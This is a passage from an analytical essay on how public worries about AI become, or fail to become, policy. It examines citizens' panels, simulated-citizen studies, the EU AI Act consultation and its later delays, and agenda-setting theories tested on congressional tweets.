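At the start of the day, each participant typed in one concern about AI. Of the 26 answers published from Liverpool, eight were about losing jobs. When the organisers asked again at the end of the day, only two of 23 answers mentioned jobs. Some people may have typed their second-biggest worry the second time, but Harris and colleagues say that the focus on overstretched public services moved the discussion away from job losses. The concern remained as a condition that AI should assist nurses, teachers and police officers without replacing them. This is a different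 demand because it protects the quality of a service. For example, a rule that a doctor must check every scan does not help a warehouse worker who fears redundancy.

In the final hour the groups discussed safeguards, and their demands were much closer to legislation than the Belgians' had been. They wanted independent regulators with the power to impose and enforce restrictions, a right to choose a service without AI, and a law to stop companies from using public-service data for commercial gain. However, the facilitators wrote up these demands afterwards from transcripts, and participants did not vote on the wording that day, so the write-up refers to "many participants" instead of giving a count.

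### Eleven people at a summit

The People's Panel on AI met in November 2023, in the week when the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, brought together eleven people from across England. They questioned experts, went to public events held alongside the summit and discussed what they had heard. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists their seven recommendations: a global governing body for AI that includes citizens, a British system of governance centred on citizens, public awareness campaigns, training for people whose work changes, a continuing national conversation, a shared vision of AI that serves human needs, and transparency at all times.

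Four of the seven demands are mainly about who should take part in decisions. The other panels also wanted more public participation. The Belgian panel proposed a separate panel on the economy, and the Cambridge and Liverpool groups wanted citizens, including children, to help govern AI. People who find that they can handle a hard subject naturally want others to have the same chance, and the Belgian panel's belief in the ability of citizens chosen by lot rose from 3.8 to 4.4 out of five. A government can grant such requests without restricting any use of AI.

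Two of the British recommendations proposed specific mechanisms, a training fund paid for by employers and a "black box flight recorder" for AI models. The recorder would protect companies' intellectual property and be opened when something goes wrong. A drafter could turn the recorder proposal into duties to keep records and to disclose them after an accident. The EU's draft AI Act of 2021 already required high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, so a similar rule in a later law would not show that the panel had influenced it.

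The table sets one worry from each panel beside the demand that it turned into.

| Panel | Worry | Demand | What a drafter would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | "Current harms of AI, particularly through social media" | Awareness campaigns at home, in schools and at work, covering risks such as social media addiction | Someone to run and pay for them, and any duty at all on social media companies |
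| Belgian panel, 2024 | "we all need human contact, and we fear that this will disappear" | A person involved throughout a decision that uses AI, able to explain or intervene | Which decisions count, and how an inspector would check |
| ai@cam workshops, 2024 | "More profiteering in public services" | Savings from AI go back into the same public service | A way to measure the savings, and a penalty |

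In the British case, people worried about what companies do, but the demand was for the public to learn to cope with it. The Belgian demand covers decisions, but a lonely patient may want company more than an explanation.

### Asking people to name who should act

Panels are slow and small, so some researchers have used a survey to ask people directly who should act and what they should do. For *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 Americans online. Each read three short stories, written by GPT-4 and set five years ahead, about harms from AI in the news and media. For each story, they wrote four pairs of an actor and an action that actor should take. The researchers merged duplicates and removed ideas that could not become policy, which left 228 pairs for ten kinds of harm.

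A second group of 86 people rated each pair for agreement, from 1 to 7, and for priority, as low, medium or high. Agreement was high, averaging 5.65, and they marked 48% of items as high priority. The first group had named government more often than anyone else, in 27% of the pairs, but government accounted for only 10% of the five top-rated pairs for each harm, compared with 36% for news publishers and 22% for technology companies. Fact-checking was rated highest, followed by transparency and education. The words "ban" and "limit" appeared most often in the lowest-rated pairs.

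The ratings suggest that people want the organisations closest to a harm to fix it and have little desire for the strongest kind of law, though all the harms concerned the media, where a ban can look like censorship. As in a poll that reads out a list of priorities, nobody had to give up one measure to get another. The study therefore doesn't show whether bans on AI in journalism would get more or less support if people had to choose between measures.

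A stakeholder-action pair is much more useful for drafting a law than a poll answer, because it includes a responsible party and a required act. Some rare ideas also got a fair hearing. Only one person suggested that technology companies should need users' consent before training personalisation algorithms, so a consultation that counted mentions would have ranked the idea near the bottom, but the second group gave it an average score of 6.24.

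The format has no place for a trigger, an enforcer or a penalty, and the researchers' editing removed details that a drafter would want. They changed "Congress" to "government" and "Meta" to "technology companies", though whether Congress or a regulator must act matters a great deal to a bill. They also removed most suggestions that families and friends look after one another, since no law can order that. Most importantly, participants never heard anyone object to their ideas. The median participant read three stories and produced twelve pairs in 17 minutes.

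The researchers first ranked the harms by earlier public ratings, with extra weight on severity. A policy expert on the team then replaced three of the top ten, changing job roles, clickbait and the monopoly of opinion, with bias, missing fact-checks and overreliance on AI, which seemed more open to policy intervention. This was sensible if the aim was to help policymakers. But it means that some of the filtering described by the institutional filtering hypothesis happened before any participant saw a story, so the results cannot show that public worries convert easily into policy.

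Barnett and colleagues had another language model turn the ratings for each harm into a one-page "policy fact sheet", with actions grouped by actor and disagreements marked. They call the sheets a proof of concept and say that a real one would need a much larger, representative sample. They also found some of the popular ideas implausible, and thought the idea that governments should punish the sharing of false information was potentially dangerous. A legislator could learn what people want from a sheet that includes such ideas, but could not use it as a draft law.

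### Simulated citizens

The same team then used the pairs to search for good combinations of policies. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, took three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism in the media. For political manipulation alone there were 31 possible actions, and therefore more than two billion possible packages. The team scored a package with the formula

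*F* = α*M* − β*C* + γ*D*

where *M* is the expected reduction in harm, *C* the cost and *D* the public's rating, and the Greek letters are weights that the user chooses. To get *M*, a language model rewrites each story as though the package were in force, and a model tuned to match lay people's judgments scores how much less severe and widespread the harm now seems. The team's own experts set *C*. *D* multiplies the priority that lay people gave an action by their agreement with it. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the better-scoring packages, does the searching.

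Requiring news publishers to be open about their use of AI had the lowest possible cost score and an average agreement of 7 out of 7. Government legal action against news organisations that spread fake news averaged 5.8 for agreement, but it received the highest possible cost score because at least one expert judged it infeasible. When the team weighted cost, agreement and harm reduction equally, the algorithm chose only a few measures, with low cost scores and high agreement. When the team put harm reduction first, the algorithm chose many varied measures.

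The weights therefore strongly affect the result, and choosing them is a political decision. The formula also defines cost as the burden on whoever must act, so a measure scores lower if it is expensive for a technology company, however much the company earns from the harm. *M* is even weaker evidence, because it measures how bad a story sounds when a model writes it with the policy working. Barnett and colleagues say that it captures perceived harm reduction, and that such simulations should "support, never replace, decision-makers".

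A team at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago involved real people but gave each of them an AI representative. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* first tested the method on personas that language models wrote and then played. In 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents, the personas were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The team saw much disagreement only after switching to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, where one side's gain is another's loss.

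In 5,947 of these budget discussions, personas got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or were built on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence. People who know how to instruct an agent would therefore have more influence than people who don't, and professional lobbyists would presumably learn to do this quickly.

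746 participants tried three procedures: joining the discussion directly, sending an agent, or giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part directly. Sending an agent scored 68% of the way from the single system to direct participation on satisfaction, and 82% of the way on fairness. Those are good results for a method that takes far less of a person's time. But each person who took part directly was talking to four AI agents that played other personas, so the study did not compare agents with a real panel. Participants also revised their views more when they took part directly than when an agent did it for them, and in Belgium that kind of change was much of what the weekends produced.

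The basic objection is that simulated citizens are not participants. A persona has no job to lose, and it cannot decline an invitation or complain that the report left it out. The second *Barnett* study lists known weaknesses of such models, including caricature and too much uniformity. These are worst for marginalised groups, whom panels work hardest to recruit. An agent that speaks for a real person avoids part of the basic objection. The DeepMind team suggests that agents could also discuss private information that companies and governments cannot readily share with the public, but then the person could not check how well the agent had argued and would have to trust the organisation that ran the discussion.

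Using software to summarise what people said is less contentious. During the Belgian panel, a company recorded some discussions and used GPT-4 to summarise the transcripts. The summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes, though they missed a few details. Microphone quality mattered most.

### Participation-washing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that lends an organisation legitimacy without giving participants any power. Sloane, Moss, Awomolo and colleagues (2020) warned AI developers against it in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, and pointed out that AI systems already depend on a great deal of unpaid and unrecognised work by users. They wanted developers to recognise and pay for participation as work, fit consultation to its context, and build lasting relationships with communities when the aim was justice.

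The way the panels were run answers some of these criticisms. They paid people, though €320 for three weekends is about €53 a day, well under a third of what a participant in Liverpool received. The Belgian organisers published the objections along with the messages. Their panel did not just produce slogans either, since its members admitted in print that they had not reached a developed view on the economy. Defenders can also say that these exercises never promised legislation. The ai@cam dialogues, for example, were meant to inform the university's own Policy Lab, and Barnett and colleagues describe their method as a way to inform policymakers without replacing them.

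The reply about promises is weaker than it looks, because participants form expectations anyway. The Belgians wrote that they had done their part and "now we expect decision makers to do their share of the work". In *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, one of them hoped for "concrete actions". Their programme provided for Belgian and European officials to give feedback at a closing ceremony, but American agencies have a much stronger duty to answer significant comments on a proposed rule. Whether a panel is a sham depends more on whether anyone with power had to give reasons for ignoring it than on how sincerely its organisers listened.

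### Words and laws

A panel's influence on what other people say is the easiest effect to find and the easiest to overrate. "Leave no one behind" was one of the Belgian panel's main messages. At the closing event Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, said that "we should ensure we leave no one behind", according to AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event*. She may have taken the phrase from the panel, but the United Nations had used it as a slogan since 2015. The deputy head of TechUK, a British trade association, told the People's Panel that its presentation was the most important event of his week. Two weeks later, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) reported that the panel had been mentioned in the write-up of an event on AI and the climate, and asked readers to send in other mentions.

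Showing that a panel affected a law would take stronger evidence that its demand was not already in the draft, that an official received it while the text could still be changed, and that a provision then changed. The British organisers, the Belgian organisers and ai@cam document no such change, and the timing alone rules it out for the Belgian demand on deepfakes. Newer panels have at least moved towards the form that drafters need. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met in November 2025, after a survey of 734 people, and produced issues, objectives and 20 separate proposals. A legislator can adopt one of these proposals without the others, which is hard to do with a general vision.

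## What became of the submissions on the EU AI Act?

The European Union's consultation on AI led to a law, whereas comments on the American Action Plan could at most change a strategy. The European Commission published a White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020 and took comments until 14 June. It proposed a draft law in April 2021, which became the AI Act in 2024. Hundreds of organisations had put their demands in writing around the time of the consultation, and anyone can compare them with the finished text. This makes the Act a good test of institutional filtering, the hypothesis that enforceable wording helps a demand become law.

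The European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) reports 1,215 answers to an online questionnaire, 84% of them from EU countries. Respondents also submitted just over 400 position papers.

### Six concerns to choose from

The questionnaire asked people to rate six concerns about AI from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The concerns were that AI may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, lead to discriminatory outcomes, take actions that nobody can explain, make it harder for people who are harmed to get compensation, and be inaccurate. *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a form filled in by the app developers' trade association ACT, contains the wording.

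The consultation form's list of concerns did not include job loss, catastrophe or losing control of AI, and "workers' rights" appeared only in brackets, as an example of a fundamental right. The introduction mentioned climate change, but only as a problem that AI would help to solve. Respondents could add other concerns in a box of 500 characters, or about 80 words. ACT used it to complain that the question was "framed negatively". European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, gave five of the listed concerns top marks and accuracy a four, and used the box to add others (*AI Consultation Response*, 2020).

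Some people raised worries that the consultation form did not list. The Commission noted that a number of citizens had written about jobs in their position papers, and that respondents had added "a loss of control or choice" to the risks listed in the part of the form on safety and liability. It gave no percentages for these worries, because people had raised them in their own words. The most quoted figure from the consultation is the 90% who marked breaches of fundamental rights as important or very important. Wahl (2020), in *Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*, says these respondents "fear" such violations, which is a stronger claim than the question supports. Because jobs were not on the list, the figure doesn't show whether people worried more about their rights than about their work.

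Respondents disagreed much more about what to do. Asked whether existing law could deal with these concerns, 42% wanted new legislation, 33% thought current law might have gaps and 3% thought it fully sufficient. Among citizens, 56% wanted new legislation, compared with 41% of small and medium-sized companies and 11% of large ones. According to the Commission's text, 43% supported limiting new duties to high-risk uses and 31% opposed it, though a chart in the same report reverses the figures. Wahl's summary agrees with the text. Support for the limit was highest among large companies, at 63%.

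A second list on the form mattered more for the law. It offered six possible requirements for high-risk AI, covering training data, record-keeping, information about the system, accuracy and robustness, human oversight, and clear rules on liability and safety. Between 83% and 91% of respondents found each one important or very important. The first five became duties for high-risk systems in the 2021 draft and stayed in the final Act. The Commission dealt with liability in separate proposals and withdrew one of them, a directive on liability for AI, in 2025. The Commission wrote the list before anyone commented, so a large part of the Act's content came from the White Paper, and respondents approved it.

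### How far companies differ from everyone else

In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) used the marks on these two lists to compare companies with other organisations. They excluded 460 answers without an identifiable sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, leaving 505 organisations. For each organisation, they averaged the marks for the six concerns and, separately, the marks for the six requirements.

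Companies and business associations averaged 3.92 out of 5 on concern, compared with 4.39 for academic institutions and 4.60 for non-governmental organisations. On the requirements, business averaged 4.18 and the other groups between 4.54 and 4.76. Business was therefore less worried and less keen on strict rules, but only by about half a point, and every group scored high. The gap was wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector. Technology companies seemed somewhat less concerned than other businesses, though the evidence for that is weak, and they rated the requirements about as highly as other businesses did.

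The three researchers treat the requirement score as a measure of how far an organisation prefers protection to innovation, but respondents never had to choose between the two on the form. A company can mark human oversight as very important and still lobby for an exemption from it. The half-point gap therefore probably understates the disagreement, which is clearer in the comments. CCIA Europe, a trade association for the computer industry, warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation", while PICUM, a network that works with undocumented migrants, wanted outside bodies to check compliance.

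### Does procedural language survive better?

*What Survives Legalisation* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared the submissions with the law. Lake started from 440 position papers and kept 326 after removing those that were very short or not in English. The removed papers included one in German from the Austrian trade union federation, so the filter excluded some of the people most likely to write about jobs.

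Lake wrote keyword rules and applied them to each sentence. A sentence containing "dignity" counted towards fundamental rights, for instance, and one containing "certification" counted towards standards. Explicit demands weighed more than descriptions. Lake added up the weights by theme to give each paper a profile, adjusted for length. A clustering algorithm then sorted the papers into six groups by similarity of profile. Lake chose six as a compromise, and five groups gave nearly the same result.

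The last step compares each group's profile with the profiles of the White Paper and the Act. For a group profile *a* and a text profile *b*, the measure is cosine similarity,

(*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

which is 1 when both give the themes the same relative weight and 0 when they have no theme in common. A group loses alignment if its similarity to the Act is lower than its similarity to the White Paper. All six groups lost some.

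| Group | Who is in it | What its papers stress | Loss of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical governance (the largest) | Companies and academic institutions above all, with some public authorities and standards bodies | Standards, certification, transparency, risk assessment | Smallest |
| General or mixed | A fairly even spread | A bit of everything | Second smallest |
| Rights | 43.5% non-governmental organisations, 14.5% each from academia and business | Fundamental rights, discrimination, democratic accountability | In between |
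| Medical and sectoral safety | Medical associations, health technology firms, patient groups | Patient safety, fit with existing medical rules | Larger |
| Innovation and competitiveness | Start-ups, innovation networks, some public bodies | Competitiveness, building up an AI industry and its skills, test environments for new systems | Among the largest |
| Industry | 41.9% companies, 27.9% business associations | Proportionality, legal certainty, cost of compliance | Among the largest |

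Governance and regulation grew by far the most of any theme between the White Paper and the Act. Bans and biometric surveillance also took up a larger share, while innovation and growth took up a smaller one. Rights language survived where lawmakers could turn it into a prohibition or an oversight duty, and general ethical language declined. Lake concludes that legal form determined which concerns survived, since well-resourced industry groups lost more ground than groups that wrote about procedures.

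The trouble with this inference is that Lake's method would have found much the same growth in governance language even if nobody had answered the consultation. The White Paper discussed opportunities and options, while the regulation had to name authorities, set procedures and fix penalties. Lake acknowledges that the two documents do different jobs and compares proportions for that reason, but the proportion of procedural language also rises when a policy paper becomes a statute. Papers that already read a little like a statute will therefore resemble the statute most, whether or not any official read those papers.

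The choice of keywords makes this worse. "Regulation" is one of the keywords for the governance theme, and the text of the AI Act uses "this Regulation" throughout to mean the Act. Lake removed boilerplate from the texts but does not discuss this phrase, which could account for a good part of the largest shift in the thesis. Lake's list of examples has other odd matches. A sentence that mentions the Catalan Competition Authority counts as a belief about markets. A sentence from IDEMIA, which sells biometric technology, counts towards the biometrics and surveillance theme, although it promotes facial recognition by asking that citizens hear about its benefits. Lake also reports in the main text that about 9% of sentences per document were classified, but the appendix gives a median of 51% unclassified, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

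Comparing themes is also a poor way to detect lobbying. An industry group often wins by getting something deleted or narrowed, and a deleted duty leaves no words to match. Papers asking for a wide definition of high-risk AI would look like papers asking for a narrow one. Lake argues that the pattern already appears in the Commission's proposal, before Parliament and the member states worked on it, but the thesis compares only the White Paper and the final Act. It therefore provides no evidence about the three years in which most of the bargaining took place. Lake also cites Tallberg and colleagues as showing that shared beliefs matter more for influence than resources do, but their study measured what organisations wanted and left influence to future research.

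Lake acknowledges much of this, and says that the thesis documents outcomes and cannot establish causes. Applying the same rules to other EU laws, as Lake proposes, would show how much governance language any regulation contains. Applying them to the 2021 draft would separate the Commission's choices from the negotiators'.

### Three demands followed to the end

Individual demands make a better test, because we can see how enforceable each one was when lawmakers received it. Campaigners wanted organisations to assess how AI would affect people's rights before using it. They also wanted a way for people to complain and some control over AI's environmental impact.

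**The rights impact assessment.** In 2020 civil society organisations repeatedly asked for a mandatory rights impact assessment for every use of AI. The demand was procedural, and data protection law already had something like it, so on the filtering hypothesis it should have done well. The Commission left it out of the 2021 draft. Access Now, a digital rights group, asked again in its *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), this time for all high-risk systems.

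The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act included a fundamental rights impact assessment, as Article 29a. It covered nearly everyone who used a high-risk system. Users would have had to consult representatives of the people affected, and to give up using the system if they could not find a way to reduce the harms. Opponents argued that the duty would duplicate requirements elsewhere. AWO (2023), a data rights agency, addressed this objection in a legal opinion that August.

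Article 27 of the final Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers that use AI to choose between job applicants do not have to do one. Those covered must describe how they will use the system, who may suffer harm and what they will do about it, and then notify a supervisory authority. The final Act dropped the duties to consult and to stop. Organisations can rely on an existing data protection assessment for the parts it already covers, which partly answers the complaint about duplication. The Act sets no EU-wide maximum fine for breaching Article 27, so penalties depend on national law.

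This is a procedural duty on the strength scale, and its coverage shrank at almost every stage. It may also be hard to carry out well. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found in interviews that many people who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically (FRA, 2025).

**The right to complain.** In the first consultation, SHERPA (2020), an EU-funded research project on the ethics of AI, asked for an effective way for the public to complain and get redress. The 2021 draft gave individuals no such right. *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, then made specific proposals: companies should have to respond to complaints quickly, consumer groups should be able to act for individuals and in the general interest, the Act should be added to the list of laws that allow collective lawsuits, and outside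 bodies should normally check high-risk systems.

The Act adopted some items on this list and not others. Article 110 added the Act to the list of laws that can be enforced through collective lawsuits. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, so a consumer group can complain in its own name. But companies have no general duty to answer complaints, and providers still check most of the listed high-risk uses themselves.

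Article 85 is also weak. The authority must take a complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but the article does not require it to tell the complainant what happened. Parliament's version included that duty and a right to take the authority to court. Both already exist in EU data protection law, so lawmakers are unlikely to have thought them unenforceable.

**Environmental limits.** None of the six concerns on the 2020 form covered the environment. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 draft describes AI as a means to "socially and environmentally beneficial outcomes". The draft mentioned sustainability as a possible subject for voluntary codes of conduct. Later that year, more than a hundred civil society organisations asked for public information on AI systems' energy use, resource use and emissions. They did not ask for limits, perhaps because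 they expected to be refused.

The Act sets no limit on energy use. Developers of general-purpose models must record how much energy a model is known or estimated to consume, and show the record to regulators who ask for it. The public has no right to see it. The Commission must ask standards bodies for methods to reduce energy use, and must report by August 2028 on whether binding measures are needed. Other measures are left to voluntary codes. On the strength scale, these rules are closest to a reporting duty, and they would do little for people living near a data centre.

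### What lobbying adds to the explanation

Filtering explains well why a wish such as "AI should serve people" never became an article, but it explains the changes made between 2021 and 2024 much less well. Parliament's Article 29a was already written as legislation, with a responsible party, a trigger and a required act, so vague wording was not why it was shortened.

The rules on which systems count as high-risk changed in the same direction. In 2020, businesses had complained that the definition was unclear, and some respondents objected to always treating recruitment as high-risk. The 2021 draft automatically classed every system on a list of sensitive uses as high-risk. Under Article 6(3) of the final Act, a provider can decide that its system is exempt because, for example, the system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares a decision that a person will make. The provider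 must document that judgment and register the system, and it cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people. Many civil society groups campaigned against the exemption. A fixed list is simpler to enforce than a provider's assessment of its own system, so a filter that favours enforceable rules should have kept the list without the exemption.

Companies did press for changes of this kind. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had sent EU officials a paper in 2022 arguing that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves. After Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, about 150 business executives signed an open letter asking for laxer rules.

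It is much harder to show that a letter or a meeting changed an article. The national governments' draft required no rights impact assessment and Parliament's required a broad one, so negotiators who compromised between the two could have arrived at Article 27 without hearing from any company. Governments also had their own reasons to resist, since their police forces, welfare offices and immigration services would have to write the assessments and their regulators would have to answer the complaints.

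Industry did not get its way overall either. Only 11% of large companies saw a need for new legislation in 2020, and four years later they faced a regulation with fines in the millions. Legal form and bargaining may explain different things. Legal form seems to have had the most influence on what kind of provision a concern could become, and so roughly on how strong it was, while bargaining by companies and governments seems to have decided how many people and situations the provision covered. Three demands are too few to settle this, and because campaigners chose all three, they are weak evidence of what happened to equally precise demands from industry.

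### The delay of the high-risk duties

One specific industry demand has a clear outcome. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus and the French AI company Mistral, publicly asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. That November the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Parliament approved the amendments to the AI Act on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. They took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

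*Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a note by the American law firm Cooley, gives the new dates. Duties for the listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit and policing, now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Duties for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, begin on 2 August 2028, a year late. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, as did the rule that people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot. The executives therefore got somewhat more than half of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems and none of it for general-purpose models.

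In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities for "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The standards were late, and a company cannot easily prove that it meets a requirement when nobody has settled how to measure it. But the amendments also belonged to a wider campaign. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), there have been ten packages since February 2025 to simplify EU law on subjects from farming to chemicals. A government that wanted fewer burdens on business in general needed little persuading to reduce them for AI.

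Besides the delays, the regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance will usually escape the high-risk duties. Most of those duties no longer apply directly to machinery, which has its own EU law. Some companies just above the size limit for small firms get lighter paperwork. But the regulation also banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers rejected the Commission's proposal to drop the registration requirement for providers who exempt themselves under Article 6(3), though they simplified the procedure.

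According to the recitals, these changes leave the level of protection unchanged. That is broadly true of the duties that remain in the text, but those duties will not protect people who apply for a job or a loan before December 2027. The rights impact assessment was postponed to that date along with the other high-risk duties, but the right to complain was not. Since August 2026 people have been able to complain about breaches of the Act, although the rules on high-risk systems do not yet apply.

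Some systems will be exempt for longer. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, a deadline that Cooley lists as new but that was already in the 2024 Act. A welfare office that installs software in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before the high-risk duties apply. A bank that installs credit-scoring software in the same year might never have to assess its effect on customers' rights, as long as the design stays much the same.

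## Do lawmakers follow the public's attention to AI?

Bargaining between companies and governments explains much of what happened to the AI Act after 2021, but not why lawmakers take up some worries about AI and leave others alone. Political scientists who study agenda-setting mostly think that public worry and news coverage help prompt lawmakers to act but are seldom enough, though they disagree about what else is needed.

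### What a worry needs besides attention

According to John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a public concern needs an existing remedy and a lucky moment to become law. Kingdon described three mostly independent streams of activity: problems competing for officials' attention, proposals that specialists are developing, and politics, meaning elections, interest-group campaigns and shifts in the public mood. Specialists try out their ideas on each other for years, over lunch, at hearings and in draft bills. In passages reproduced by the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon compares this to natural selection in a "policy primeval soup", where only some ideas survive.

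Occasionally a *policy window* opens, giving advocates a short time to attach a favourite proposal to a problem that officials now care about. An election is the usual example, but Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) also lists a newly appointed judge among the changes that can help. If Kingdon is right, the AI worries that advance will be those with a workable remedy already drafted when a window opens. Institutional filtering also favours finished proposals, but on Kingdon's account they can sit unused for years until the politics changes.

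Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's ideas to 63 documents on AI strategy that the US government published between 2016 and 2020. Broad statements about ethics were common, but officials often failed to turn them into specific policies. They had more success with privacy than with inequality. Schiff tentatively suggests that engineers can offer technical fixes for privacy, whereas remedies for inequality would clash with promoting innovation. Some ethical aims survived because they supported innovation. Officials wanted trustworthy AI, for example, partly so that more consumers would use it. Nearly every document called for public participation, yet most of the concrete recommendations named experts from industry or government.

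Kingdon's theory is easy to apply too loosely. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, cites a 2016 review of more than 300 articles, which concluded that researchers shared Kingdon's vocabulary but not the definitions. Once a law has passed, anyone can say that a policy window allowed it, so the prediction can be tested only if someone identifies the window beforehand.

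*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), a book proposal, starts from a reversal in public opinion about nuclear power. In 1955 Americans expected it to make electricity "too cheap to meter", and two decades later they thought it dangerous. The way people generally understand an issue is its *policy image*. While nuclear power had a good image, the officials and companies who favoured it could run the policy among themselves. Critics who got nowhere with them could still appeal to other institutions, or *venues*, such as courts and state governments. Baumgartner and Jones's article on civilian nuclear policy describes how an image that fails in one venue can succeed in another, and how quickly this can break up an arrangement that suited an industry. This suggests that a worry about AI will advance when campaigners stop presenting it as technology policy and present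 it instead as, say, a matter of child safety or fair hiring, to an institution that already deals with such issues.

Deborah Stone paid more attention to blame. She argues in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022), an essay first published in 1989, that people treat a difficulty as a political problem once they see human action behind it. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, lists her four kinds of story. In an accidental story, the cause is fate or bad luck, such as a flood. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly did harm. In a mechanical story, the cause is a thing without a will that does what people set it up to do. In an inadvertent story, a deliberate act had consequences that nobody wanted.

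AI events often fit several of these stories. When a hiring program rejects more women than men, a critic can say that the employer chose not to test it, and the employer can call the result an unforeseen side effect. If Stone is right, concerns where someone is clearly to blame, such as a person who makes a fake video or a company that ignores a warning, should advance faster than the fear that a system will do something its makers never wanted.

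Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, committees and other arenas can each handle only so many problems at once, and a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. Concerns with new incidents every week should therefore get more attention than concerns about slow changes or events that have not happened. AI as a whole also competes for attention with inflation and health care, which may be one reason so few American voters rank it among their top two issues.

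These predictions overlap but differ most over hypothetical harms. In Kingdon's account, a fear of catastrophe could still become law if someone had a bill ready when the politics shifted, whereas Hilgartner and Bosk would expect newspapers to stop covering it before then.

### Tweets from the public and from Congress

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024), a political scientist at Purdue University, directly tested whether Congress follows the public on AI. Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, the 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress sent in the same period, and 5,773 New York Times articles. Schiff then used keyword lists to sort them by *frame*, the way a writer describes an issue. The innovation frame covers economic growth and productivity, the competition frame mostly concerns China, and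 the ethics frame includes bias, rights, transparency and safety. A tweet could fall under several frames or none.

Schiff then compared the groups week by week. The main method, an ARIMA model, accounts for a series' own trend and momentum and estimates how much of the remaining movement the other series explains. A plain correlation would be misleading because interest in AI was growing everywhere and busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks. The table gives the change in congressional tweeting in a week when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, a large but not extraordinary rise. The *p*-value is the probability of finding a link at least that strong if none existed.

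| Frame | Usual congressional tweets per week | Extra tweets | Increase | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public led congressional attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but had no special influence when it talked about ethics. In the other direction, the public tweeted only 1% to 3% more in weeks when Congress was busy.

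The contrast between 22% and 2% is weak evidence of who leads whom. The model compares tweets from the same week, and its *p*-values are nearly the same in both directions (0.003 and 0.002 for all AI tweets, 0.149 and 0.161 for ethics), as one would expect if public and congressional tweets were rising and falling together. The percentages can differ so much just because a few congressional tweets a week vary far more, in proportion, than the public's 31,000.

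Schiff's other model, which is more useful here, includes the public, Congress and the Times together and uses the previous two weeks to predict the next. Public attention accounted for about 9% to 10% of the variation in congressional attention, and Congress had no comparable influence on the public. Schiff warns that this does not prove cause, since an outside event could have drawn the attention of both.

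The result for ethics is also less clear than it sounds. The ethics and innovation estimates differ by 0.2 tweets, and the *p*-values imply that each has a standard error of a little under 0.2 tweets. The data therefore can't show that Congress responded less to the public on ethics than on economics. They do count against the idea Schiff set out to test, that the public would be more influential on ethics, where many people think it has the most to contribute.

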